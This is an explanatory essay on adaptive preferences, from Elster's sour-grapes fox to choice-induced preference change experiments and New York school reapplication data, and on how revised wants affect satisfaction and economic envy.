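# Adaptive preferences: revising wants after failing to obtain them, and the effect on satisfaction and envy

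## What it means to revise a want after failing to get it

An adaptive preference is one that formed or changed because of what a person could or could not have. The usual example is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. A hungry fox jumps at grapes high on a vine, cannot reach them, and walks off saying they aren't ripe anyway. Philosophers and economists became interested in the fable because it raises a problem for a common way of judging a division of goods, which is to check how far people got what they wanted. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, he has lost nothing by that standard.

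The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants*. Elster was arguing against the form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants, so he had to define what the fox in the fable does. He calls it adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust their aspirations to their possibilities. This happens "behind my back", as he puts it, so the person does not decide on the change and may not notice it. Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and Elster supposes that something like a drive relieves the tension. For a possible mechanism, he points to the psychologist Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash).

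By this definition, the new preference need not be harmful. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster's notion refers only to a process, and contrasts it with the one the philosopher Serene Khader proposed in 2011. Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing and formed under conditions that were bad for that flourishing. A student who loses interest in a particular dormitory room after failing to get it has an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, but almost certainly not in Khader's.

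### Other ways a want can change

Stoics and Buddhists recommend wanting less, and a person who follows their advice also ends up with wants that fit the world. Elster calls this character planning and distinguishes it from the fox's unconscious change of wants. The planner sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Elster thinks the results often differ too. A planner can in principle limit her wants to exactly what is possible, whereas the unconscious process tends to go further than necessary. The planner also usually comes to value what she can have more highly, while the fox comes to think less of what he can't have. A man in an imperfect marriage might cultivate his wife's good points, or he might dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down. But Elster concedes that in general one can tell the two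 processes apart only by looking at how the want came about.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, thinks the line between adaptation and planning is blurry because Elster draws it in three ways that don't coincide. Elster sometimes says that adaptation is causal and planning is not, but planning also has causes. He also says that adaptation is unconscious, but Colburn replies that most preferences form unconsciously, including ordinary desires for food and sleep, and nobody objects to those. If the difference is instead that drives produce adaptation and second-order desires produce planning, then a constantly hungry woman who deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food is hard to classify, since she acts consciously but a drive is behind what she does. Colburn proposes a criterion of covert influence, under which a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense when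 the person is necessarily unaware of what explains it. This criterion is clearer, but hardly easier to apply from outside.

Changing a preference through learning is different from adapting to circumstances. Elster discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city for higher pay but might well prefer city life once he had moved. He may have learned what the city is like, or he may just have resigned himself to it. To distinguish the two, Elster imagines sending him back to the countryside. He would still prefer the city if he had learned something, but would return to preferring the countryside if he had adapted. Elster admits that the test is rough, because addictions can also be irreversible, and addicts have not necessarily learned anything about the alternatives.

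Habit is harder to classify. Elster does not separate it from adaptation, and he contrasts learning with "habituation and resignation." But not every habit is an adaptive preference. Elster argues that if someone wants to do a thing, is free to do it, and knows that they are free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. A man who orders the same coffee every morning on a street full of cafés has only a habit. If he came to like the only coffee on board a ship, the lack of alternatives may have shaped his preference.

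Precommitment, the deliberate narrowing of one's own options, differs from adaptation because the preference comes first and leads to the restriction. Elster says some people marry to create a barrier against leaving each other on a whim. The fox, by contrast, changes what it wants because its options are already restricted. Precommitment can still turn into adaptation if a couple's wish to stay together comes to depend on the barrier. Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation, in which other people shape someone's wants for their own purposes. Rulers may benefit when their subjects are content with little, but in his account the subjects adapt because they find frustration intolerable.

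### What the fox might mean

The fable itself is a slightly bad example of adaptive preference, as the philosopher Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). The grapes are not sour, so a fox who thinks they are is mistaken about them. He would have made no mistake if he had simply stopped wanting them. The economist Serge Kolm makes the same complaint in one of the epigraphs to the book's *Sour grapes* chapter. He says the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if the fox had reached it by seeing through his desire, but it rests on an illusion about the grapes.

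So the same words could come from a fox who no longer wants grapes, from a fox who wants grapes as much as ever but believes that this bunch is sour, or from a fox who knows perfectly well that the bunch is ripe, still wants it, and is saving face. Elster has a human version. Someone who misses a promotion may say "my superiors fear my ability", which misreads the situation, or may say that the top job isn't worth having, which is a change in what they value. (They may of course believe neither and say it to colleagues all the same.)

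Lowering the vine may not distinguish the three foxes, because adaptive preferences, on Elster's account, are reversible. The face-saver would come back for the grapes when nobody was watching. The fox with the false belief would leave this bunch alone but eat from the next vine, or change his mind after a taste. The fox who has lost his desire would walk past both vines if the desire stayed lost. But he stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach, so putting them within reach may bring the desire back, and he would then look just like the face-saver.

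Elster discusses a real case with this ambiguity. *The American Soldier*, a large study published in 1949, found more frustration about promotion in the branches of the US forces where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to beliefs, arguing that frequent promotion gave soldiers excessive hopes. Elster suggests that wants might explain the correlation equally well, if people stop caring about promotion where it is rare and are free to want it again where it becomes common enough.

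A fourth possibility is that the fox is honest and changes neither his wants nor his beliefs. He would still rather have had the grapes, but he now counts any day with some supper as a good one. Economists and psychologists call the result a person treats as good enough their aspiration level. Lowering it can make someone more satisfied without changing how they rank the options.

A related but distinct change is in how a person uses the numbers on a survey. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* formally models respondents who answer the same question on qualitatively different scales from one year to the next, and distinguishes this from adaptation and from changes in the reference point. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, based on interviews with 100 UK residents, found that many people never use the top of the scale and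 that major shocks appear to alter what its points mean. A person who answers seven both before and after a great disappointment may therefore not be reporting the same level of satisfaction.

### Satisfaction and envy as measurements

A preference list is a person's ranking of the available goods from most to least wanted. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (Feng and Coreno, 2024) uses strict lists, in which no two goods tie. Preference satisfaction is the degree to which a person has what they prefer, whether or not they feel content. The simplest measure of it is where the good they received ranks on their list.

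Reported satisfaction is a person's answer when asked how satisfied they are. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which advises statistical offices on such surveys, recommends the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" with answers from 0 to 10. According to the guidelines, the intended answer is a considered evaluation of one's life, not a report of one's mood. The guidelines also offer similar questions about a job, health or standard of living. A person can report high or low satisfaction whether they got their first choice or their last.

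Envy has a technical sense in economics that goes back to a test Duncan Foley proposed in 1967. Each person imagines changing places with every other person, and the allocation is equitable if nobody wants to change. Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, explains that if people care only about their own goods, the test reduces to whether anyone prefers another person's goods to their own. If nobody does, the allocation is envy-free. In symbols, where *x*ᵢ is what person *i* holds, this means that for every pair of people *i* and *j*, person *i* ranks *x*ᵢ at least as high as *x*ⱼ.

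In economics, a person envies someone if they would rather have that person's goods than their own, whatever they feel about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* describes the emotion as distress at a rival having some good that one lacks. In its example, fancying someone else's linens is not yet envy, though it would be in the economic sense if one preferred those linens to one's own. Velez avoids the phrase "envy-free" for his own, wider version of the economic test, partly because readers could take it to refer to the emotion. The economic definition has the advantage of using only each person's own ranking, so nobody has to compare one person's happiness with another's. But this also means that the amount of envy can change when a person's ranking changes.

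### Three people and three rooms

In a queue allocation, people take turns, often in random order, and each takes the remaining good they like best. Economists call this serial dictatorship, or random serial dictatorship when a lottery sets the order. *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that include allocating dormitory rooms and tickets for oversubscribed shows and games. Nobody can gain by misstating their preferences, so people's choices are decent evidence of what they wanted at the time. People can envy only those who chose before them, since they could have taken the good of anyone who chose later and didn't.

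Suppose Anna, Boris and Carla have to divide an attic room, a balcony room and a cellar room among themselves. Their preference lists follow an example from Connor and colleagues.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | attic | balcony | cellar |
| Boris | balcony | attic | cellar |
| Carla | attic | cellar | balcony |

Anna and Carla both rank the attic first. Feng and Coreno observe that this rules out an envy-free result, because whichever of them does not get the attic will prefer the other's room. A lottery over the order gives everyone the same chance of every place in the queue, but it does not remove envy even on average. Across the six possible orders, Anna gets the attic three times, the balcony once and the cellar twice, while Boris gets the balcony five times. Suppose the attic and the balcony are each worth about 1 to Anna, with the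 attic slightly ahead, and the cellar is worth nothing. Her own lottery is then worth about 4/6 to her and Boris's about 5/6, so she prefers his by a ratio of 5 to 4. Connor and colleagues proved that over all such problems this ratio can get as high as √2, about 1.41, and no higher.

If the lottery now puts Boris first, Carla second and Anna last, Boris takes his first choice, the balcony, and Carla takes hers, the attic. Anna gets the cellar, her third choice, and envies them both.

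Some weeks later, Anna's list begins to change. She decides the balcony was noisy, so the cellar rises to second place, behind the attic. Later she stops liking the attic too. Boris and Carla keep their lists the same, and nobody moves.

| Anna's list | Place of the cellar on it | Whom Anna envies | Average place across all three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| attic, balcony, cellar (original) | third | Boris and Carla | 1.67 |
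| attic, cellar, balcony | second | Carla | 1.33 |
| cellar, attic, balcony (revised) | first | nobody | 1 |

By the end, everyone has their first choice and the allocation is envy-free. This was impossible under the original lists, however the rooms were assigned.

Elster tentatively suggests that when a person's options change, an autonomous change of preference may turn a strict preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but should not reverse a strict preference. Anna fails this condition because she used to prefer the attic to the cellar and now prefers the cellar to the attic. If she had become indifferent between the rooms, she would have met the condition and still stopped feeling envy, since envy requires a strict preference for someone else's room. Strict lists like Feng and Coreno's don't allow indifference, so on them Anna can stop envying Carla only by reversing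 her preference.

The other things the fox might have meant would leave different traces. If Anna only tells people she likes the cellar best, a researcher who works from stated lists will record the same improvement in both measures, although her preferences haven't changed. If she has come to believe, wrongly, that the attic leaks, her list does change, but it may change back the first time she visits Carla in the rain. If she has lowered her standard for a decent room, she will give a higher number on a survey while still ranking the cellar last and envying two people. Someone who knew only the rooms and the current lists could not even tell whether Anna had revised her list or had always wanted the cellar.

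Anna is in the room that she was in on the first day. Has anything got better?

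## Laboratory tests of whether failure changes what people want

Psychologists have been trying since the 1950s to find out whether real people change their preferences as the fictional Anna did. Most of their experiments study what people think of something after they have rejected it for something else, rather than after they have failed to get it. But the long argument over how to interpret those experiments applies to failure as well.

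### Choosing something and rating it again

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the original experiment in 1956. In his design, people rate a set of goods, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected item's goes down. Psychologists call the sum of these two changes the spread. If someone rates two posters 7 out of 10, picks one, and then rates it 8 and the other 6, the spread is 2.

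The standard explanation was Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Someone who picks one of two good posters has to accept its faults and give up the other's merits. This is uncomfortable, and the discomfort eases if the chosen poster starts to look better and the rejected one worse. The rejected poster is rather like the fox's grapes, since the person can no longer have it, although unlike the fox she once could have. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) lists studies of the effect in healthy adults, patients with amnesia, four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys.

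### The same pattern without any change of preference

In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that Brehm's design would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. They assumed only that ratings and choices both reflect what people like, and that ratings do so imperfectly.

A visitor to a print shop might rate a landscape and a portrait 7 each. How much she really likes them never changes, but any rating she gives can be a point too high or too low, depending on her mood or attention. Two 7s could therefore mean that she likes the prints equally, prefers the landscape, or prefers the portrait.

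| Real liking (landscape, portrait) | First ratings | Her choice | Second ratings, on average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8 | 7, 7 | portrait | 6, 8 | 2 |
| 8, 6 | 7, 7 | landscape | 8, 6 | 2 |
| 7, 7 | 7, 7 | either | 7, 7 | 0 |

In the top row, she likes the portrait more, but at first she happened to rate it too low and the landscape too high. She chooses the portrait because she likes it more. Her second ratings are, on average, closer to how much she actually likes each picture, so choosing the portrait seems to have made her like it more.

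If the experimenter had tossed a coin to decide which poster to call "chosen", the spread in the top two rows would have been 2 half the time and −2 the other half, averaging zero. But the visitor's own preferences decide which poster gets that label, so the errors no longer cancel. Even if she picked the poster she liked less one time in four, the average spread in those two rows would still be 1.

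The artefact can look like sour grapes. Izuma and Murayama simulated ten people rating 80 items, with fixed preferences throughout, and repeated this 10,000 times. When the simulated people chose between two attractive items, most of the spread came from a fall in the rating of the rejected one. An item with a high first rating has probably been helped by random error, so both ratings tend to fall the second time, and the rejected item's falls further. Hard choices also produced a bigger spread than easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts.

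Chen and Risen's remedy was to have some people rate everything twice before choosing. Their choice still shows which item they preferred, but it can't have affected ratings they had already given. Any spread in this group is therefore an artefact, and a real effect of choosing has to show up as extra spread among people who chose between the two ratings.

In Chen and Risen's first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the ones they had first put seventh and ninth. The spread was 2.20 places for students who chose between the two rankings and 1.75 for those who chose afterwards, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The students had made a dozen choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they picked, so perhaps they had little to rationalise. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 100 students knew they would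 get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 for those who chose between rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). If the effect is real, it accounts for about half of the spread a traditional study would have reported.

The same problem can arise in experiments that measure later choices. In a 2007 study by Egan, Santos and Bloom, which Chen and Risen discuss, children chose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. They took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the researchers inferred that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But a child who prefers sticker A to sticker B must rank the three ABC, ACB or CAB, and C comes before B in two of those rankings. So children with stable preferences should take B, the rejected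 sticker, about a third of the time.

### A mistake in the proof

Chen and Risen backed up their argument with a theorem that the artefact is always positive. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem is false in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*. The proof assumes that if people rate one item two points above another, the gap will also average two points when they rate the items again. But ratings are noisy measures of what people really like, and a wide gap in the first ratings is probably partly due to error, so it will tend to shrink in the second.

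The spread can be negative, as in one case from their counterexample, with error rates added here for illustration. Suppose item X is really worth 1, 2 or 3 and item Y is worth 2, 3 or 4, with all values equally likely. A fifth of ratings are one point too low, a fifth are one point too high and the rest are right. Someone rates X at 0 and Y at 2. X must be worth 1, the only value that could be rated 0. Y is worth 2 or, less probably, 3, for an average of 2.25. The real gap is therefore 1.25 on average, although the ratings differ by 2. If she picks Y, its lead over X shrinks and the spread is −0.75. If she picks X by mistake, the spread is +0.75. With one mistake in ten, the average is −0.6.

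Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that decades of consistently positive spreads probably still reflect something real, but they agree that the design is flawed and that the theorem holds when the two first ratings are equal. Their correction gives the older studies only limited support, because experimenters usually offer people items that they rated close together, and in the pair's own simulations the artefact is positive for such items. In Chen and Risen's experiments, too, students who chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints only at the end showed a positive spread before they chose.

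### What is left after the correction

Another way around the artefact is to make sure that the choice reveals nothing about people's existing preferences. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen showed only nonsense letters. The experimenters then told people which destination they had supposedly picked, and people's ratings of it went up. The ratings did not change when a computer openly made the choice.

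In 2013, Izuma and Murayama could find only four results with adequate controls, which together gave an effect of *d* = 0.26, where *d* is the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations. In an earlier review, studies without such controls had given an effect of 0.61. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies that corrected for the artefact, with 2,191 participants, and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that selective publication explained this effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that the average person in the choice condition shows more spread than about two thirds of the people in the comparison condition.

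Researchers still disagree about how well each correction works. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues took two items that a person had rated equally and paired one with something better and the other with something worse, instead of offering a choice between the two. The person would then probably reject the first and choose the second. Izuma and Murayama object that even these choices reveal a little about what people like, particularly when the ratings are close. But they accept a further analysis by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, which counted every item whether or not people chose as expected and still found a change in preferences.

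### A test with real money

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, got a null result. They preregistered their experiment, committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data, and they paid people according to their choices. The goods were small lotteries, such as one that paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise.

Each participant first chose between this target lottery and another that was plainly worse or plainly better, as decided by a random draw. For example, the other lottery's top prize might be 20 pence lower or higher. Anyone who prefers more money to less would choose the target in the first case and reject it in the second, so this choice did not depend on individual tastes. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was better in some ways and worse in others, such as one paying £3.70 with a probability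 of 38% and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had chosen the target earlier should have picked it more often than those who had rejected it.

People who had earlier chosen the targets picked them about as often as people who had earlier rejected them, averaging 6.05 and 6.02 times respectively over eight such pairs. The analysis covered 586 people, after the researchers dropped 132 who chose a plainly worse lottery at least once. The researchers had wanted 650 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, but the two averages are so close that a larger sample would probably not have changed the conclusion.

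Several differences might explain why Enisman and colleagues found an effect and Alós-Ferrer and Granic did not. Alós-Ferrer and Granic used lottery choices with real stakes, while much of the older work asks about imaginary holidays. They measured what people chose later rather than how people rated the options, and ratings are easy to adjust when nothing depends on them. The first choices in their study were also uninformative, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Sharot's blind choices were uninformative too and people's ratings still changed.

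It may matter more that the participants knew exactly why they had chosen as they did. Someone who takes the lottery with the bigger prize has given up nothing worth regretting, and has no reason to wonder whether she likes that lottery for some hidden reason. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that they tested only the act of choosing itself, and they leave open whether choices with real trade-offs change preferences. The value of a lottery with stated odds is also much clearer than that of a holiday or a room with a balcony. Their result is therefore good evidence that choosing does not automatically make people like what they chose, but weaker evidence about goods that people struggle to value.

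### Snacks out of reach

None of these people had failed at anything. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* (Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues, 2019) came much closer to the fable. Hungry volunteers in Paris rated snacks, then chose whether to try to win each one by squeezing a handgrip. The required force ranged from 20% to 120% of the person's maximum, so some snacks were impossible to win. The volunteers rated the snacks again afterwards, did a second round of squeezing, and rated them a final time. The analysis covered 63 people.

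Deciding to try for a snack had a small effect on its later rating, raising it with a regression coefficient of 0.09 on a standardised scale, and succeeding added a similarly small 0.04. How hard people had squeezed made no detectable difference, so there was no sign that working for a snack made them value it more. In two of the three versions of the experiment, some snacks appeared only in the rating rounds. Their ratings rose by 0.03, compared with a rise of 0.10 for snacks that people tried for and a fall of 0.07 for those they declined.

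Chen and Risen's objection applies to success as much as to choice. People who really want a chocolate bar are more likely to keep squeezing until they get it. Success is therefore partly a sign of how much they already wanted the bar, and a higher second rating may only reflect that. Vinckier and colleagues accept that their simple comparisons are open to this objection, so they used statistical models to address it. In some models, each snack had a fixed value and the ratings merely fluctuated around it. In others, what happened in the grip task affected the next rating, all later ratings, or the underlying value itself.

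The models in which the value itself changed fit the data best. These models also cover later choices, so the result suggests that people's decisions about whether to try again changed along with their ratings. When Vinckier and colleagues ran the same analysis on simulated people with fixed values, the estimated effects were close to zero, as expected.

This is some evidence that people are not just saving face when they play down something they failed to get. They lose nothing by saying they don't want it, but if they turn down another chance at it, they go without. They might also decline a second attempt because they expect to fail again. Vinckier and colleagues reply that they changed the force required for each snack between rounds in two versions of the experiment, and that expecting to fail would not explain why the ratings changed too.

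Their results still don't show that failure made the snacks less attractive. In their models, the gap in value between the snacks people won and the ones they missed widens, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether failure lowered the value of the missed snacks or success raised the value of those won. Success may account for most of the change.

A smaller experiment suggests that physical difficulty can affect how much people value something before they have tried and failed to get it. In *The Fox and the Grapes*, Gross, Woelbert and Strobel (2015) asked students what they would pay for snacks while wearing wristbands, which were loaded with metal bars for half of the snacks. The weight lowered their average offer by 10 cents, from €1.33, when the snack was in front of them, but not when they read its name on a screen. The students did not have to reach for anything, so this looks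 more like an automatic allowance for effort than a response to disappointment.

### Bad news about a test

Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent studied failure at something people might take more personally. Their six experiments, summarised in Pedersen's *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020), had 1,304 participants in Norway and the United States and included two preregistered replications. In most of the experiments, people took a practice round of a cognitive test and received made-up feedback. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, half heard that they were in the bottom 20% and half that they were in the top 20%. Everyone then predicted how happy they would be if they finished in the top 10% on the real test.

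People who thought they had done badly predicted less happiness, pride and gratitude from a top score than the other group did. They also said the test had little to do with who they were or with their future success. Then the experimenters told everyone they had earned a top score, and the two groups were equally happy. Because a random draw decided who got the bad news, Chen and Risen's artefact can't explain the difference in predictions.

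The result is odd because people usually overestimate how strongly future events will affect them. Sjåstad and colleagues interpret it as self-protection, in which people play down the test to avoid thinking less of themselves. Scientific American adds that their happiness at the end suggests they knew deep down that the test mattered.

If that is right, they resemble the fox who says the grapes are sour while still wanting them, or perhaps a fox who has fooled himself. But the experiment doesn't rule out that they really stopped caring about the test. On Elster's account, an adaptive preference can reverse once the thing comes within reach, so someone who stopped caring after the practice round could start caring again when she learned of her top score. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to find out what people wanted while success still looked unlikely, for example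 by asking them to give something up for a chance to retake the test.

Whichever reading is correct, the gap between prediction and experience matters for measures of satisfaction. Disappointed people will tend to underestimate in surveys how much they would have enjoyed the thing they missed.

### Wanting it more

Failing to get something can also make people want it more. *Lusting While Loathing* (Litt, Khan and Shiv, 2010) found that people who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but were more likely to trade it away once they got it. In a second experiment, people who had missed an expected reward were more likely to choose a similar item, but rated that item lower.

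These results make it hard to write down a person's preferences as a single ranking. The disappointed person's offer of money implies that she ranks the missed prize higher than before, but her readiness to swap it implies that she ranks it lower. A researcher who knew only about the offer could conclude that she had become more attached to what she had lost, while one who knew only about the swap could conclude that she had adapted to her loss.

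Brehm, whose design started the research on choice, later proposed reactance theory, which also conflicts with sour grapes. According to the theory, people who lose a freedom, or feel that they are about to, become motivated to get it back and find the forbidden option more attractive. For example, a child may ignore a toy until a parent puts it on a high shelf. Reactance concerns options that people thought they were free to take, so it should be stronger when someone withdraws a good than when the good was never available.

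### Outcomes that are likely or settled

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) predicted that people start adjusting to an outcome before it happens, by thinking better of whatever is probable (the sweet lemons) and worse of whatever is improbable (the sour grapes). They note that reactance and scarcity theories both imply the opposite for desirable outcomes, which should become more attractive as they become less likely.

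Earlier studies had found that people tend to rate likely events as desirable, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. But this could equally have been wishful thinking, in which people expect what they want to happen. Kay and colleagues therefore changed the apparent odds. Just before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans and varied how likely a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore appeared. In a second study, 203 students rated a rise or a cut in tuition fees that the researchers described as having a low, medium or high likelihood.

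Among people with a stake in the matter, both welcome and unwelcome outcomes seemed more desirable as they became more likely. So expecting an outcome can be enough to change someone's opinion of it, even if they haven't chosen it or tried and failed to get it. However, the participants were judging elections and fees, and a person can come to accept a president without preferring him to every other candidate.

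In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin surveyed San Franciscans around the start of a ban on plastic water bottles, people in Ontario around the start of new limits on smoking, and Americans around the inauguration of Donald Trump. In each case, people rationalised the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. They had known for some time that it was coming, so new information is unlikely to explain the difference. The surveys covered attitudes to shared circumstances rather than private goods, but the timing suggests that people do some of their adjusting only once an outcome is in place.

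### When people devalue what they can't have

People seem to devalue things mainly when they care about them. In an experiment by Tom Pyszczynski that Kay and colleagues describe, people found a large lottery prize less attractive if they thought they had little chance of winning it, but the odds made no difference when the prize was small. Kay and colleagues also suggest that a study by William and Claire McGuire may have found no rationalisation because its events, such as more expensive tickets for major sports events, did not matter enough to the students taking part.

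What the failure implies about the person also matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals*, gave 407 people in China a set of estimation problems. They told some people that the problems were a valid test of intelligence that could predict future achievement, and others that the problems were just for fun. When the test was presented as measuring intelligence, people told they had done badly expected less happiness from a future top score, much as in Sjåstad's experiments. When it was presented as just for fun, the relationship was not statistically significant.

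In another study by the same researchers, 350 people took two light-hearted quizzes. Those who were told they had done well on one and badly on the other expected more joy from a future high score on the one they had failed. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a harmless failure can make success more appealing, but a second good score on the same quiz may also just be less exciting. Their larger study gives their interpretation little support, because even among people who took the test for fun, average predicted happiness was lowest in the group that had done badly.

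The main exceptions in Sjåstad's experiments were people with high achievement motivation. Even after a bad start, they correctly predicted that a big improvement would make them happy. This limits the rule that caring more leads to more devaluation. Someone who cares a lot and expects another try may have good reason to keep wanting the thing.

Some studies may find sour grapes and others reactance partly because only some give people another chance to get what they wanted. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons had people read about restrictions on their freedom. When the restriction was certain to take effect, people viewed it more favorably and valued the lost freedom less. They did the reverse when there was a small chance that it would not take effect. This might also explain why Litt, Khan and Shiv's disappointed participants, who could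 still get the prize, were willing to pay extra for it.

In a room lottery like Anna's, these conditions lead to conflicting predictions. She cares where she lives, and the matter is settled once Boris and Carla have moved in, so she has reason to stop wanting the attic. But she came last by chance, which doesn't reflect on her, and she never turned the attic down, so she has no choice to justify. If the rooms can be exchanged in January, she may want it more than ever. For a case like hers, experiments in which people go through an assignment procedure should be a better guide than experiments with snacks and test scores.

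## Changed preferences after school assignment and matching experiments

Many cities assign children to schools by running families' preference lists through an algorithm, usually with a lottery to break ties. Where families can ask for a different school afterwards, researchers can compare what a family wanted before and after it learned its result. A school also matters more to most people than a snack or an art print, and researchers don't have to stage a failure because some families really do miss out on the school they wanted.

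### New York families who asked again

Narita (2016), in *Match or Mismatch*, used New York City's records for 2004–5, when about 90,000 families chose among more than 700 high school programmes and could each list up to twelve. The city assigned places with an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Every student applies to the first school on her list, each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, and those it rejects apply to the next school on their lists. This repeats until there are no new rejections. Schools can replace students they have provisionally kept with later applicants who have higher priority, so listing an unlikely school first doesn't hurt a student's chances at the others. Random numbers determined the order among students with equal priority.

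Families who didn't like the result could reapply in April and May by handing in a paper form with a reason. They could name up to three schools they now preferred, and they kept their assigned school if the city refused. On average, the two lists were about five months apart. The city granted 21% of the requests.

Of 91,289 applicants, 6,430 (7%) reapplied. Narita counts a reapplication as a reversal if the family asks for a school it originally ranked below its assigned school or left off its list. By this count, 71% of reapplying families, or 5% of all applicants, reversed their earlier order.

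Strategy can't easily explain most of these reversals. Suppose a family that got school S now asks for school T, which it had left off its list. If it had preferred T all along, it should have listed T above S, since this could not have hurt its chances at S, and if it had preferred S all along, it would have no reason to ask for T now. A family that had filled all twelve lines may have had no room for T, but about 80% of the reversals came from families that had left at least one line empty. Narita concludes that the families' preferences had changed.

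This assumes that families wrote their first lists without planning for the second. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) treats families as anticipating appeals when they first apply, which can affect what they list. Narita doubts that such planning would have helped families in New York, because the city refused most requests, followed no fixed rule, and was more likely to grant a request for a school the family had already listed.

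All of these reversals are moves away from the assigned school, because only families that want a different school reapply. Anna, who came to prefer her cellar room, would not have reapplied. In the records, she would look the same as a family that wanted to move but was put off by the paperwork. To find anyone like her, Narita had to model the families that did not reapply.

### How the lottery separates the explanations

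Among families who submitted the same list and had the same admission priorities, only luck determined who got their first choice. Narita uses this randomness to work out how many of the families who didn't reapply were happy with their school and how many just found reapplying too much trouble.

Suppose every family ranks two schools and is assigned one at random. If 30% of families change their minds and reapplying is free, 30% of those assigned their first choice will reapply. The same share of those assigned their second choice will stay, because they now prefer that school.

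Now suppose that reapplying is a nuisance that puts off equally many families in each group, so that only 10% of the families with their first choice reapply, while 50% of those with their second choice stay put. The average of the two figures, 30%, is still the share of families who changed their minds. The nuisance accounts for the 20-point difference between each figure and the average.

With twelve choices the calculation is more complicated, but the real figures were similarly lopsided. Only 2.5% of families with their first choice reapplied. If reapplying had been no burden, the shares of families who did not reapply at the second, third and every lower choice should have added up to 2.5%. In fact, those shares averaged about 86%.

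Families may also have stayed put because they had grown fonder of the school they got. Narita's model allows for this with an extra amount of utility, positive or negative, that applies only to the assigned school. The nuisance of reapplying can't affect which schools a family names once it has decided to fill in the form, so the new lists help to separate the two. About 40% of reapplicants used only one or two of the three lines, which suggests that they preferred their assigned school to every school they left off. (A family might also have had only one alternative in mind, in which case the model would overstate its attachment.)

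Narita estimates that families often came to like their assigned school much more, relative to other schools, than they had before, and that this lowered the reapplication rate by more than 20%. If reapplying had been no trouble, 30% to 40% of families would have reapplied, and more than 20% would have reversed their earlier ranking of schools.

This shift is the closest thing in the New York data to an adaptive preference, but it may instead reflect new information. Families probably learned more about the school they got than about the others, for instance by visiting it and finding that they liked the teachers. Narita also mentions habit, the appeal of a school that has admitted one's child, and the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. The model estimates only the combined effect of all these causes.

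### Why Narita credits learning

Narita thinks families changed their minds mainly because they learned more. On the forms, 82.3% of reapplicants cited new information about schools or about their own preferences, compared with 5.2% who cited a mistake and 4.0% who had moved. Many said they hadn't realised how far away the assigned school was or how unpleasant the journey would be. Consistent with these explanations, the schools on the new lists were over 20% closer to home and academically no worse, and schools' measurable characteristics predicted families' first choices better than they had in the first round.

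The forms were meant to persuade an official, so the reasons families gave may not be entirely honest. Narita replies that a mistake or a move would have sounded like a better excuse than new information. The changes in the lists are harder to dismiss, but they also come only from families who reapplied, who by definition had not settled for what they got. Learning could explain why those families changed their minds, but that wouldn't tell us why the others did not reapply.

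To estimate the loss from these changes, Narita calculated what the same algorithm would have done if families had submitted their later preferences at the start. Most families would have got a different school. The average loss was equivalent to more than a mile of travel every school day throughout high school, or more than 0.15 standard deviations of the utilities that a family attached to different schools. The calculation includes the same attachment to whichever school a family is assigned, and leaving this attachment out changes the result little. But it assumes that the later preferences are the better guide to a family's welfare.

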